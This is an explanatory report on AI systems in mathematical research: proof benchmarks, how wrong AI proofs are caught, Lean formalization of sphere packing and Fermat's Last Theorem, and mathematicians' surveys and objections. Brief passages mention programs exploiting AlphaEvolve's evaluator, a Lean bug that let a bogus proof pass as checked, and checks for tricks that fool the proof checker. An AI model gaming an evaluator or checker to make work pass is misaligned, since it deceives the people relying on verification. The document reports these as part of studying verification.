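The models improved quickly. In October 2026 the organisers tested five systems on ten more problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without a harness, solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Costs also fell, to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for Astra.

The problems were new, so the gain since June can't be measured exactly. First Proof wrote that ProofCouncil had solved two more problems than before, which is true only if the lost answer to problem 6 counts as a success.

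This time a wrong answer could score below zero, so a system was better off submitting nothing than bluffing. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Siege submitted answers to only five problems and got three right, while MerLean, an academic harness, solved four. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), MerLean ran on GPT-6 Astra and another OpenAI model. It still did worse than Astra alone, so a harness can evidently hurt performance as well as help it.

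Humanize was the only system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It solved none of the problems, and its attempts cost about $2,000. Referees generally considered it less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. The organisers plan to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

Citations improved more slowly than proofs. Referees found them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers also had a negative average score for exposition.

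## How are wrong AI proofs caught?

First Proof recruited thirty experts to referee about 40 solutions. But journal editors have to find unpaid referees for whatever authors send them, and AI has made papers much quicker to write. Joel David Hamkins told Quanta Magazine that he was "despairing of this ocean of slop that is overwhelming our journal systems", where "slop" means low-quality AI output. Daniel Litt complained of "pollution of the commons by AI-generated nonsense". In Tao's view, "AI without validation is too unreliable to be of use in any serious application."

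### More papers to check

Neither Hamkins nor Litt quantified the problem, and the available figures count all submissions, not just flawed ones. Monthly submissions to arXiv have almost doubled in two years. Submissions also rose at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its two previous editions each drew about 800 papers, but in November 2026 its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, contained 1,665, even though the organisers had limited each author to five.

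The programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are now public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, so the video tests whether an author understands the paper even if AI wrote it.

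More accurate models would not remove the need for checking. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) imagines a system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one and might still miss the error. With human authors, he can judge reliability by clues such as the quality of the writing and the care taken over special cases. He could not use those clues to tell good papers from bad if one system wrote them all. He would much rather have ten papers a year, each with a formal proof.

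OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October was close to this scenario. Its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and about half of the manuscripts were still unverified at release, according to Liu. Within days, three were withdrawn because of a sign error and fourteen were revised. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but they reflect only the errors found almost immediately.

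### Expert readers and numerical checks

Vakil's team trusted Gemini's proof because they could follow it line by line. This is the traditional check, but how often it fails is not well known. In 1998 Thomas Hales completed a proof that the way grocers stack oranges is the densest packing of equal spheres in three dimensions. The proof relied on a computer program of more than 100,000 lines. According to Boston Review, the referees "became exhausted and quit" after years of effort, and the journal eventually published the proof anyway.

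Experts also miss errors in much shorter texts. Kevin Buzzard had two AI models write an exposition of a standard theory in algebra. He read it through, then gave it to a company that was testing a formalization tool. The tool found a counterexample to one of the claims. Buzzard wrote in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that he had missed the mistake.

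Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that published research is "full of bugs", but that they tend to be fixable because the human author understood what the proof was meant to do. A reader can't assume that the errors in a model's proof are fixable too.

A numerical check takes less work. If a proof ends in a formula, a computer can compare the formula with worked cases, as Georgiev's team did for the Kakeya sets. A single mismatch proves the formula wrong. A match is weaker evidence, but for some claims you can calculate the chance that a false one would pass. Suppose the claim is that two polynomials of degree 10 are equal. If they aren't, they have the same value at no more than 10 numbers. So if you test them at a random whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, the chance that a false claim passes is at most 1 in 100,000.

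Most theorems can't be tested this way. The test also checks only the result, so a faulty argument for a true formula will always pass.

### A second model as referee

Researchers have measured how well language models referee proofs. Liu describes tests of OSVerify, a system from Liu's own collaborators. One AI agent divides a proof into pieces and suggests errors, and another decides whether each error is real and how serious it is. The idea is that confirming an error is often easier for models than finding one.

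The tests allowed each method to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs, because a method that rejected everything would catch every error. The table shows the share of invalid proofs each method caught within that limit.

| Method | Putnam100 (58 invalid proofs) | Hard2Verify (163 invalid proofs) | First Proof problems (59 invalid proofs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model as judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
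| Vote among 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that a single judge could stay within the limit only by passing every proof. The developers used weak models to imitate problems that a model can't reliably handle, so stronger models should do better on the same proofs.

When most proofs are wrong, even a fairly good referee can pass more wrong proofs than right ones. Suppose 80 out of 100 proofs are wrong, as Jang and Ryu estimated for ChatGPT's arguments. At the rates in the table for First Proof problems, OSVerify without extra training would pass about 34 of the wrong proofs and 19 of the 20 right ones, so nearly two-thirds of the proofs it passed would be wrong.

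Repeating the check may not help much either. Liu and two colleagues used AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI found nothing wrong with an early draft in twelve rounds of checks. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places, and suggested fixes. If each round had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would be 1 in 4,096. The error may have been unusually hard to spot, or the models may tend to miss the same errors.

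OSVerify also found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. The company's internal review had missed these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the preprints' main conclusions still held. Liu chose these examples to show what OSVerify can do, so they are weak evidence of how often it misses errors.

### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof doesn't depend on a referee's judgement in the same way. Here is a small theorem in Lean, which says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

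```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b m n : ℕ)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  use m + n
  omega
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces four non-negative whole numbers. The second gives the assumptions that a is twice m and b is twice n. The third states the conclusion that there is a number k such that a + b is twice k.

The proof comes after the word "by". The line "use m + n" gives m + n as the value of k, so Lean must then check that a + b = 2 × (m + n). The last line calls omega, a built-in procedure that can prove simple facts about whole numbers. Lean then reports "No goals", meaning nothing is left to prove. If you changed m + n to m + n + 1, the proof would fail.

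A small core program called the kernel checks every step of the detailed proof that omega has to produce, so you don't have to trust omega itself. If the kernel works properly, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, the definitions and Lean's axioms.

But the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Suppose someone adds the assumption a < 0 to the theorem above. No number of this type is less than 0, so the assumption is never true, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from it, even a = a + 1. A mistake like this is easy to see in a short theorem but much harder to find among hundreds of definitions. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the equations of fluid flow, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one, according to Liu.

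A formal proof may also assume a theorem that nobody has formalized. In May 2026 the start-up Logical Intelligence formalized an AI-written counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős, but assumed a result from number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version without that assumption. An AI model had written 1.2 million lines of Lean for it in three weeks.

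When the statement uses only familiar definitions, checking it can be very quick. In July a mathematician sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-generated counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard replied that he wasn't reading informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean version. The 1,076-line version arrived four hours later.

He first scanned the file for anything that might damage his computer, since Lean is also a programming language. He then confirmed three things:

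- The statement used only concepts from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, whose definitions he trusted.
- It said that a counterexample existed.
- Lean accepted the proof.

This took him less than five minutes.

The checking software can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean show a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Such a fix protects all later proofs, and a computer can recheck the old ones, whereas there is no comparable way to find everything that human referees have missed.

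### Why far more mathematics could now be formalized

Formalizing a proof by hand can take years. Hales's project to formalize his sphere-packing proof began in 2003 and took eleven years. In September 2025 Kontorovich wrote that he could not even state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, because the libraries lacked the necessary definitions. He thought mathematics was growing faster than the libraries, so formalization would never catch up unless AI sped it up.

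Lean's role in autoformalization is much like the evaluator's in AlphaEvolve. When Lean reports an error, the AI model revises its translation, and nobody has to read the failed attempts.

This helps to explain why Tao told Quanta Magazine that "for the first time" it felt possible to formalize "a significant fraction of mathematics through AI". Later results support him. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million lines. Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, compiled Claude's code himself and ran the standard checking tool on it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

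Line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI-written code tends to be longer than necessary. In an online discussion in February, Buzzard (2026) guessed that AI-written proofs would be ten times as long as an expert's. Even allowing for that, 13 million lines in 11 days is far more than people could write.

### The sphere-packing proofs

An earlier case, about sphere packing, brought out the disagreements about AI-written Lean code. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the E₈ packing is the densest arrangement of equal spheres in eight dimensions. It fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. She and four colleagues soon solved the same problem in 24 dimensions, and she received a Fields Medal in 2022.

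To prove that nothing does better, she used a theorem by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. It says that a suitable function f sets an upper limit on the density of every packing:

f(0) ÷ f̂(0) × (volume of a ball of radius 1/2).

Here f̂ is the Fourier transform of f, which describes f as a combination of waves. The main conditions are that f is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin and that f̂ is never negative. In eight dimensions the ball has volume π⁴/6144, so if f(0) is 16 times f̂(0), the limit is π⁴/384, which is the density of the E₈ packing. Viazovska constructed such a function.

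In March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, set out to formalize the proof. With several colleagues, they wrote a detailed plan in ordinary mathematics and about 20,000 lines of Lean. The start-up Math, Inc. contributed some results from its AI system, Gauss, in late 2025 and then stopped communicating. On 30 January 2026 its chief executive met Hariharan and told him Gauss had finished the eight-dimensional case, according to the Sphere Packing Project.

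Gauss finished formalizing the 8-dimensional proof in five days. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that it increased the code to 80,000 lines, which a clean-up reduced to 60,000. The team had expected to need another six months, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026). Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks, working from the published paper without a plan from the team. The code for both cases grew to 500,000 lines before Gauss cut it to about 200,000.

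In Lean, the final theorem for eight dimensions is only that the "sphere packing constant" equals the density of the E₈ packing. Its meaning depends on definitions elsewhere in the code. For example, a packing is defined as a set of centres at least a distance r apart, each with a ball of radius r/2. If someone had typed r instead of r/2, the balls could overlap, but the final theorem would look the same.

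People had written these definitions before Gauss took over, so the team checked that Gauss had not changed them. They also checked that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, looked for tricks that might make the checker accept a wrong proof, and ran a separate checking tool.

### Can others build on the code?

The people who had started the project cared more about understanding the proof better and building a library that others could use than about producing a correct proof. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, called the formalization by itself "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. Hariharan had also planned for part of the work to become a student's undergraduate thesis, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*.

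The code was poorly suited to a library. Hariharan and colleagues found proofs hundreds of lines long alongside separate proofs of trivial facts, such as 4 = 2 + 2. Gauss repeated itself where a person would have written one reusable lemma, and it re-proved some results already in Mathlib. Cleaning up the code was harder than generating it.

Bessis called the result an "unaudited vibe-coded blob" of 200,000 lines, meaning that AI had written it with little human review. He asked who would want to add it to the shared library. He also thought the announcement had removed the incentive to improve the code, since mathematicians get credit for being first and very little for tidying.

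Math, Inc. replied that a proof that compiles "is not the end of the story" and promised to keep working with the team on the code. The company's Auguste Poiroux admitted that "we didn't fully consider the consequences". He later wrote the progress report with Hariharan, Viazovska and others, which suggests that the collaboration continued. In April they were still cleaning up the code and working out how closely Gauss had followed the intended proof.

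After the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard gave a broader reply, saying that AI-written formal proofs "are now robust enough to be built upon" and pointing out that the proof had many layers. Another user quoted his statement under a post by jlebar (2026) on the forum Hacker News. This is good evidence that an AI system can build on its own code, but not that people can use the code easily. Anthropic concedes in its paper on the proof that the code is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept".

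Mathlib's reviewers are also short of time. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, links the growing backlog of proposed additions partly to AI coding tools. In an online discussion of one AI-generated contribution, Mathlib maintainer Johan Commelin (2026) wrote, as a personal opinion, that such code is so easy to generate that it isn't clear why people should spend time reviewing it. Formal proof spares referees from looking for false steps, but someone still has to decide which contributions are worth keeping.

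One proposed solution is to put AI-written proofs in a separate library. In Tau Ceti, an experiment of this kind, people decide what to formalize and AI systems write and review the code. Under its review rules, the AI reviewers must look for statements that are empty or don't mean what they should. The project describes AI-written definitions as "a priori, untrustworthy" and expects trust to grow as more theorems are built on them. In this plan, making mathematics clear remains the job of people and of libraries such as Mathlib.

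### The six-dimensional sphere

Mathematicians had understood and accepted Viazovska's theorem long before Gauss formalized it. But in August 2026, a new theorem got a formal proof before experts had fully understood the argument.

The theorem answers Heinz Hopf's 1947 question about which spheres have a complex structure. An ordinary sphere, such as the surface of a ball, has one because you can divide it into overlapping pieces and label each point in a piece with a complex number, so that the labels match up smoothly where pieces overlap. In higher dimensions, each label is a list of complex numbers. A complex number consists of two real numbers, so only spheres of even dimension can have a complex structure. By 1951 mathematicians had ruled out every even dimension above 2 except 6.

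On 23 August Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. He had used Claude to write a paper of about 100 pages, which Mohammed Abouzaid described to Kakaes as "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed. Alexeev then formalized a version of the result in Lean, and the geometer Philip Engel did enough of the calculations to convince himself and wrote a clearer exposition.

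Abouzaid said the formal proof was making mathematicians confident that the statement was correct. But he added that the work of digesting Alpöge's argument and understanding how the formal proof relates to it had "just begun". In November, Liu wrote that experts were still examining the construction.

An influential 1996 paper claimed that no such structure could exist. Mathematicians now think that paper is wrong. The formal proof gives them a strong reason to think so, but it doesn't show where the older argument fails, so someone has to read the paper to find the error.

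In Tao's account of how a proof enters mathematics, verification comes before explanation. The two used to go together, because referees needed an explanation they could follow. Lean can verify a proof without one. Lance Fortnow observed on Computational Complexity (2026) that researchers have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up in a way others can understand. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on the equations of fluid flow, held back one result because it did not yet have a Lean proof.

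## How many mathematicians changed their view, and what do they fear to lose?

Kakaes chose whom to interview, so his Quanta Magazine article can't show how common the quoted views are among mathematicians. Of the fourteen people he quoted by name, more than half had ties to AI companies, and six had worked with Google DeepMind. Tao and Gómez-Serrano wrote their AlphaEvolve paper with two DeepMind mathematicians, one of whom also ran AlphaEvolve for Ellenberg, Libedinsky and Williamson. Two of Vakil's coauthors worked for DeepMind at the time. Ryu had since joined OpenAI, and Ono had become the "founding mathematician" of the start-up Axiom, where Charton also works.

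The article mentions no such tie for the other six. Two of them, Venkatesh and Hamkins, made some of its most critical remarks, as one would expect if company ties make people more positive. But Pak and Schmitt, who also had no reported tie, praised language models. Ono worked for an AI company but was "deeply concerned" about AI's effect on work and training. According to Boston Review, Williamson told an audience in January 2026 that industry labs "are not primarily motivated by intellectual curiosity".

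People who work with the companies also know things that outsiders don't, because AlphaEvolve isn't public. Only those with access could find out how much hints helped or how programs exploited the evaluator. Outsiders can still check the proofs these people publish, so the bigger risk is that those whose problems suited the tools will expect too much of them on other problems.

### What the companies want from mathematicians

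Avigad told Quanta Magazine that companies now see combining machine learning's insights with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), written by a working group of 16 researchers, gives a more concrete reason for their interest. A program can check a formal proof without human help, so a company can generate and check huge numbers of problems and use the results as feedback in training. The strategy assumes that skill at proving theorems carries over to other kinds of reasoning.

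Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University and a member of the working group, thinks the companies also want publicity. He wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that both optimists and pessimists worry that industry claims distort the public image of mathematics. A reader who seems to work at Google disagreed in a comment on Harris's blog post *News, rumors, gossip*, calling it a common misconception that AI companies want to "solve math" as a marketing gimmick. A Google employee would be in a good position to know the company's motives, but would also have an interest in how people see them.

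AI companies are recruiting leading mathematicians. Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced a few hours later that he was joining OpenAI, Coda Story reported. As more experts make this move, it will become harder to find people who know the newest systems well and have no stake in them.

### Surveys and counts of papers

No published survey seems to show how mathematicians as a group view AI, or how many have changed their minds. A team of PhD students began one in October 2025, as Li (2025) announced in *Survey on AI Tools in Mathematics*. They advertised it in a machine learning channel on a forum for Lean users, where people interested in AI are easier to find than people who ignore it.

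Estimates of AI use among scientists in general vary widely because they measure different things. In an Elsevier survey of 3,200 researchers from all fields, 58% used AI, up from 34% a year earlier, according to Cursor's *Elsevier reports*. Yang (2026), in *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, found that only about 2.1% of a sample of scientists used Anthropic's coding agent in February 2026. Contaldi (2026) notes that mathematicians had the lowest rate in that study. But the study sampled scientists with accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and would have missed a mathematician who discussed proofs with a chatbot every day.

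The best evidence about mathematicians comes from their papers. For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) collected all 32,944 mathematics submissions to arXiv from 1 March to 20 August 2026. They had a language model look for statements about the authors' use of AI and quote a passage to support each answer. It found such statements in 3,575 papers (about 11%). In 1,712 papers (about 5% of all submissions), the authors reported what Jin et al. call substantive use, such as help with constructing a proof, formulating a problem or formalizing an argument. In the rest of the 3,575, they mentioned only tasks such as editing, coding and literature search.

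| 2026 | Papers | Any disclosed AI use | Disclosed substantive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,265 | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| April | 5,097 | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| May | 5,525 | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| June | 6,106 | 9.3% | 4.1% |
| July | 6,464 | 14.9% | 7.3% |
| 1–20 August | 4,487 | 24.1% | 14.1% |

In the month before the Quanta article came out, about one paper in 72 disclosed substantive use of AI. By August, one in seven did. The article therefore described a small minority, at least judging by disclosed use, and most of the growth came later.

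These figures leave out anyone who used AI without saying so. Part of the increase may reflect greater openness, since in June the Leiden Declaration asked mathematicians to disclose their tools. The language model may have misread some papers, and volunteers were still checking a sample by hand. The counts begin in March 2026, so they don't measure how quickly use spread in 2025, when the change began according to the article.

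AI use varies widely between fields. About 12% of papers in combinatorics and 13% in metric geometry disclosed substantive use, compared with 2% in both numerical analysis and partial differential equations. A combinatorialist and a numerical analyst could therefore honestly give very different accounts of what their colleagues do.

### More papers and more authors

Contaldi avoided the problem of disclosure by counting only papers and authors. Not counting papers also listed under computer science, arXiv received 3,945 mathematics papers in September 2025 and 8,203 a year later. The number of distinct authors rose from 8,267 to 13,536, which accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in papers. The number of single-author papers rose even faster, from 1,142 to 3,049.

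The timing suggests that AI agents contributed to these changes. The share of single-author papers had been steady for years and began to rise around September 2025. Total submissions in mathematics broke from their earlier trend in March 2026, a few months after companies released models that could work alone for long periods. Contaldi's own paper is an example of what such models can do. Under Contaldi's direction, Claude retrieved the data, did the analysis and wrote the first draft in less than four hours.

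Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, asked how much of the growth was specific to mathematics. They found a weighted mix of other fields that closely matched the number of mathematics listings from 2018 to 2025, then used it to predict 2026. From January to August, mathematics had 47,127 listings, 11.9% more than predicted. They repeated the test on the 14 other fields that were suitable, and none departed as sharply from its prediction. Researchers in those fields were presumably using AI too, so the 11.9% may understate AI's total effect on mathematics.

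Neither study can identify the papers that used AI, and neither measures opinion.

### Using AI without approving of it

A mathematician may use AI often and still object to it. Schmitt, who tolerated the models' errors because their ideas were good, was one of the 16 people who wrote the Leiden Declaration. At a number theory conference in Utah in August 2026, Harris had lunch with four colleagues who all paid for AI services and used them in research. Yet he thought almost everyone at the conference hated the AI industry. Harris is a prominent critic of AI, and people who agree with him tend to seek him out, so his impression of the whole conference is less reliable than what the four colleagues told him about their own habits.

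People who use AI also disagree about how much it helps. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that he spent about two-thirds of his time using it. Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, used language models fairly often but estimated that they sped up his research by no more than about 15%. They saved time on coding and literature searches, which had never taken up much of his day. His own understanding limited his progress, and he thought 2026 was the first year in which talking to the models had, on balance, improved that understanding.

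Pixton gives an example of a promising answer that wasted his time. He asked a model to prove a statement by a method he suggested, and it produced a four-step argument. The first step contained a small observation he had missed. The other three relied on plausible lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair them, then replaced them with a better argument of his own. He later thought he should have kept the observation and ignored the rest.

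Some mathematicians use AI, but not for proofs. *Claude Code for the Working Mathematician* recommends the tool for routine tasks but warns that it can mislead people who use it to try to discover new mathematics. Others avoid AI on principle. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes two collaborations that made important advances, one that treated AI as indispensable and another that excluded it on ethical grounds.

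### The Leiden Declaration

The declaration appeared on 2 June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. A copy saved later that month lists 2,616 signatories, including students and physicists as well as mathematics professors. The signatures show that many people were concerned, but they don't measure the share of mathematicians who agreed.

The working group began with what it wanted to preserve. A proof should establish that a statement is true and explain why, and checking it should not require a company's secret knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians should also choose their own questions. The group feared that they would increasingly choose questions AI can handle over those experts consider important. People who can't get access to commercial tools, or refuse to use them, could then be at a disadvantage in hiring and funding.

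The figures on AI use are compatible with this fear. Combinatorics accounted for 23% of the papers with substantive AI use but 10% of all the mathematics papers that Jin and colleagues examined. AI may be drawing effort towards the problems it is good at, or combinatorialists may have found it useful for problems they already cared about.

The group's recommendations are moderate and do not ask anyone to give up AI. Besides disclosing their tools, mathematicians should look for the human sources of AI-generated ideas and publish in peer-reviewed journals instead of relying on press releases. Funders should support laboratories independent of industry. The group also suggested that protecting the values of mathematics might be worth some delay in results.

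Supporters of the declaration stress different things. Ulrike Tillmann, the union's vice president, wrote that AI "opens new and exciting opportunities" as well as raising questions. Ilka Agricola, in remarks published by the University of Edinburgh, saw "fantastic possibilities" in AI as a research assistant but called most of what was going on "a total mess where science itself is under attack".

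Harris reports a common criticism that the declaration gave too little attention to AI's benefits, and replies that the news media had been publicising those for years. The blog post *The Leiden Declaration* raises the harder problem of an important conjecture whose shortest proof would run to ten billion lines, too long for anyone ever to understand. Mathematicians would have to decide whether to accept a result they could check only by machine, and the declaration offers them little guidance.

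### The case for refusing

Harris made a fuller case in "Knowledge Collapse", an essay in Boston Review in June 2026. He argues that mathematicians do research in order to understand, and that a correct proof nobody understands does not serve that purpose. He gives the example of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with 1,200 hours of computing. Nobody seriously doubted the reasoning behind the calculations, but critics objected that part of the proof was hidden inside the computer. Harris thinks formal proof checkers have the same limitation, because they can confirm that an argument is valid without making anyone wiser.

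Harris also objects to the way companies use mathematicians' work. An email to his department offered experts $185 to $400 an hour to help train an AI model. The experts would have no claim on the results and might never learn which company had commissioned the work. He contrasts this with ordinary research, which mathematicians choose for themselves and share freely.

Harris would object to an unexplained proof even if it were certainly correct, so better AI doesn't weaken his argument. But people can sometimes understand what AI produces. Ellenberg's team needed only a few days to understand the hypercubes, and Vakil's team got a new idea because Gemini's proof was so clear. Harris accepts that small projects can use AI to improve understanding without relying on commercial products.

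Others reject AI altogether. Max Weinreich, a specialist in algebraic dynamics, calls for "total opposition" to its use in mathematics. According to *Math after AI* (2026), he wants departments to adopt anti-AI policies for student work and reserve some jobs for mathematicians who avoid it. In a talk abstract on Florida State University's *AI and mathematical research* page, he calls on individuals, departments, journals and institutions to act together. Coordination matters because a young mathematician who gives up AI alone may publish less than competitors who use it.

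Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, has called for a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems and urges mathematicians not to work for AI companies or accept gifts from them. Chu writes in *Mathematicians need to act* that the immediate problem is how effective the models have become, and that "top mathematicians I know are crashing out". Kirwin Hampshire, a PhD student at the University of Victoria, described a spiritual crisis after language models found counterexamples to several important conjectures. His July post received nearly 1,300 likes and more than 400 comments within weeks.

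Chu and Hampshire clearly no longer thought AI was too error-prone to matter, and this made them more hostile to it. A count of people who now take AI seriously would include them alongside its enthusiasts.

It is unclear how many young mathematicians feel this way. One speaker at the Utah conference told Harris that at least five young participants thought colleagues who worked with AI companies deserved to be shamed. About 100 attendees were students or early-career researchers. Harris assumed that the attitude was widespread, but a secondhand report about at least five people is weak evidence for that.

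### How supporters of AI reply

The reader who defended the companies on Harris's blog also pointed out that human mathematics is less reliable than young critics may think. The reader estimated that almost every paper of any length contains serious mistakes, and said language models had helped catch many in the reader's own work. This is a good reason to use AI for checking, though it doesn't address the objections to the companies or to proofs that nobody understands.

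*Math after AI* warns critics against relying on tasks that AI supposedly can't do. It says that anyone who hopes AI will never pose problems, explain mathematics well or build theories is bound to be disappointed. If so, a defence of human mathematics would need to rest on why people value doing it, which is largely what Harris argues.

Etingof (2026) takes a more practical position in *Use of AI in mathematical research*, a guide for students and other beginners, and advises them to make the most of AI "in order to know more mathematics". Harris would presumably agree with the goal, but they differ over whether people who rely on AI will end up knowing more, which matters especially for students.

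### Students

Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI can instantly solve many of the problems teachers set, which may discourage students from "building up their mental muscles". Hamkins used to set a good deal of homework but said he no longer could, because AI wrote a substantial fraction of what students handed in. He considers homework highly valuable for learning but has moved the work into the classroom. Ono had a "rosy picture" of AI in research but, like the unnamed mathematician, worried about how new researchers would be trained.

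Teachers can supervise a quiz, but research training takes years of mostly unsupervised work. A doctoral student often begins with a modest problem that an adviser thinks is within reach. Language models can now solve some of these problems, so an adviser may be tempted to do the work without a student.

Contaldi suggests that single-author papers may have increased because senior researchers are doing without students. If so, the damage would appear slowly and be hard to reverse. But arXiv's records don't show how senior an author is, so the additional papers could also come from students working independently or from newcomers to the field. The large increase in the number of authors gives some support to this.

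Contaldi also cites a study of American doctoral dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The share of abstracts containing AI-written text rose from 1.7% in 2023 to 29% by early 2026. Graduates with such abstracts were less likely to stay in academia, but this doesn't show that AI harmed their training, since students who already planned to leave may have been more willing to let AI write for them. The figures also cover many subjects besides mathematics, and AI-written text in an abstract is weak evidence that AI did the research.

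A controlled experiment would be better evidence. Some students would practise with AI and others without it, and then all would take the same test unaided. The results would help someone like Hamkins decide what homework to set. They would reveal less about research, because a short test can't measure whether a person has learned to choose good questions or to persist with one problem for months. Someone would have to follow doctoral students for years to find that out, and the tools would keep changing during the study.

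### Understanding

Venkatesh worries that established mathematicians could also lose direct experience of understanding. He told Quanta Magazine that "there are infinitely many ways to formulate any piece of math" and that human values guide the choice between them. Lean would accept two correct proofs of the same theorem even if one made the main idea obvious and the other obscured it. In 2026 he co-wrote an essay on the subject, *Shaping the future of mathematics in the age of AI*, which Jin and colleagues cite among works on credit, access to commercial models and the role of human judgement.

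Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, holds a similar view. He told the University of Edinburgh that "the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics" and compared ideas to children, who need years to grow.

Pixton's experience gives this worry some support. He finds language models poor at explaining mathematics, because they either include a lot of detail without showing what matters or summarise so heavily that the result is wrong or meaningless. First Proof's referees had noticed a related fault in the models' proofs. According to *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, Tao wants mathematicians to speak up more about the parts of their work that AI tools leave out.

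But Pixton also finds the models good at checking whether he has missed something simple, such as an easy counterexample. He usually thinks about a question himself before asking, and sometimes he finds the answer just by writing the question out carefully. A person who asked for a finished proof at the start would miss that benefit.

At a workshop that OpenAI held in August 2026, Daniel Litt described how understanding might fail on a larger scale. The organisers asked participants to assume that AI would become far better than people at mathematics, and Litt told a story in which mathematical progress stalls anyway. He called his talk "The End of Mathematics" but stressed that the story was not a prediction and that he expected people to adapt.

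### The value of a craft

Williamson is excited about AI, but he takes the fear of it seriously. Nervous jokes about becoming obsolete were common at the January 2026 Joint Mathematics Meetings in Washington, where he gave a series of lectures on AI. He told the audience it would be a mistake to respond with ignorance and fear. He also told Kakaes that mathematics is a craft people have dedicated their lives to, and that there was some possibility that "its value may be greatly diminished".

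One reply, quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, is a 2014 argument that mathematicians have always kept ahead of computers. Calculations that once counted as research became routine, and mathematicians moved on to other questions. On this view, if machines took over much of today's research, mathematicians would reclassify it as "computation".

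This is reassuring about mathematics as a subject, as long as people can still find something to do that machines can't. It is less reassuring for a mathematician who has spent decades mastering a technique that a model can now carry out for a few dollars. They could still do mathematics for pleasure, but universities might be less willing to pay for it.

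## Have the limits that the mathematicians named held?

How much of the craft loses its value depends partly on how much of it AI can do. In April 2026, the people in the Quanta article still saw firm limits to that. Some of their statements describe the models of early 2026, so later progress can make them outdated but not wrong. Others are forecasts, which events can contradict.

| Who | Statement in April 2026 | Kind |
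|---|---|---|
| Kakaes | No single new result is a world-beating breakthrough | Description |
| Tao | AI models are like jumping robots that can clear a 6-foot wall but can't plan a route up a mountain | Description; he allowed that 6 feet might become 10 or 100 |
| Pak | AI will make no dent in the question of whether π + e is a fraction, which will stay open for centuries | Forecast |
| Litt | Within 20 years, AI will produce mathematics that is "in many measurable ways" better than any person's | Forecast |
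| Everyone Kakaes interviewed | AI will not replace mathematicians | Forecast |

### Why the Erdős problems fell first

The statement about breakthroughs was out of date within six weeks, because of a problem that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand open questions in his papers and letters, often with a cash prize. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website.

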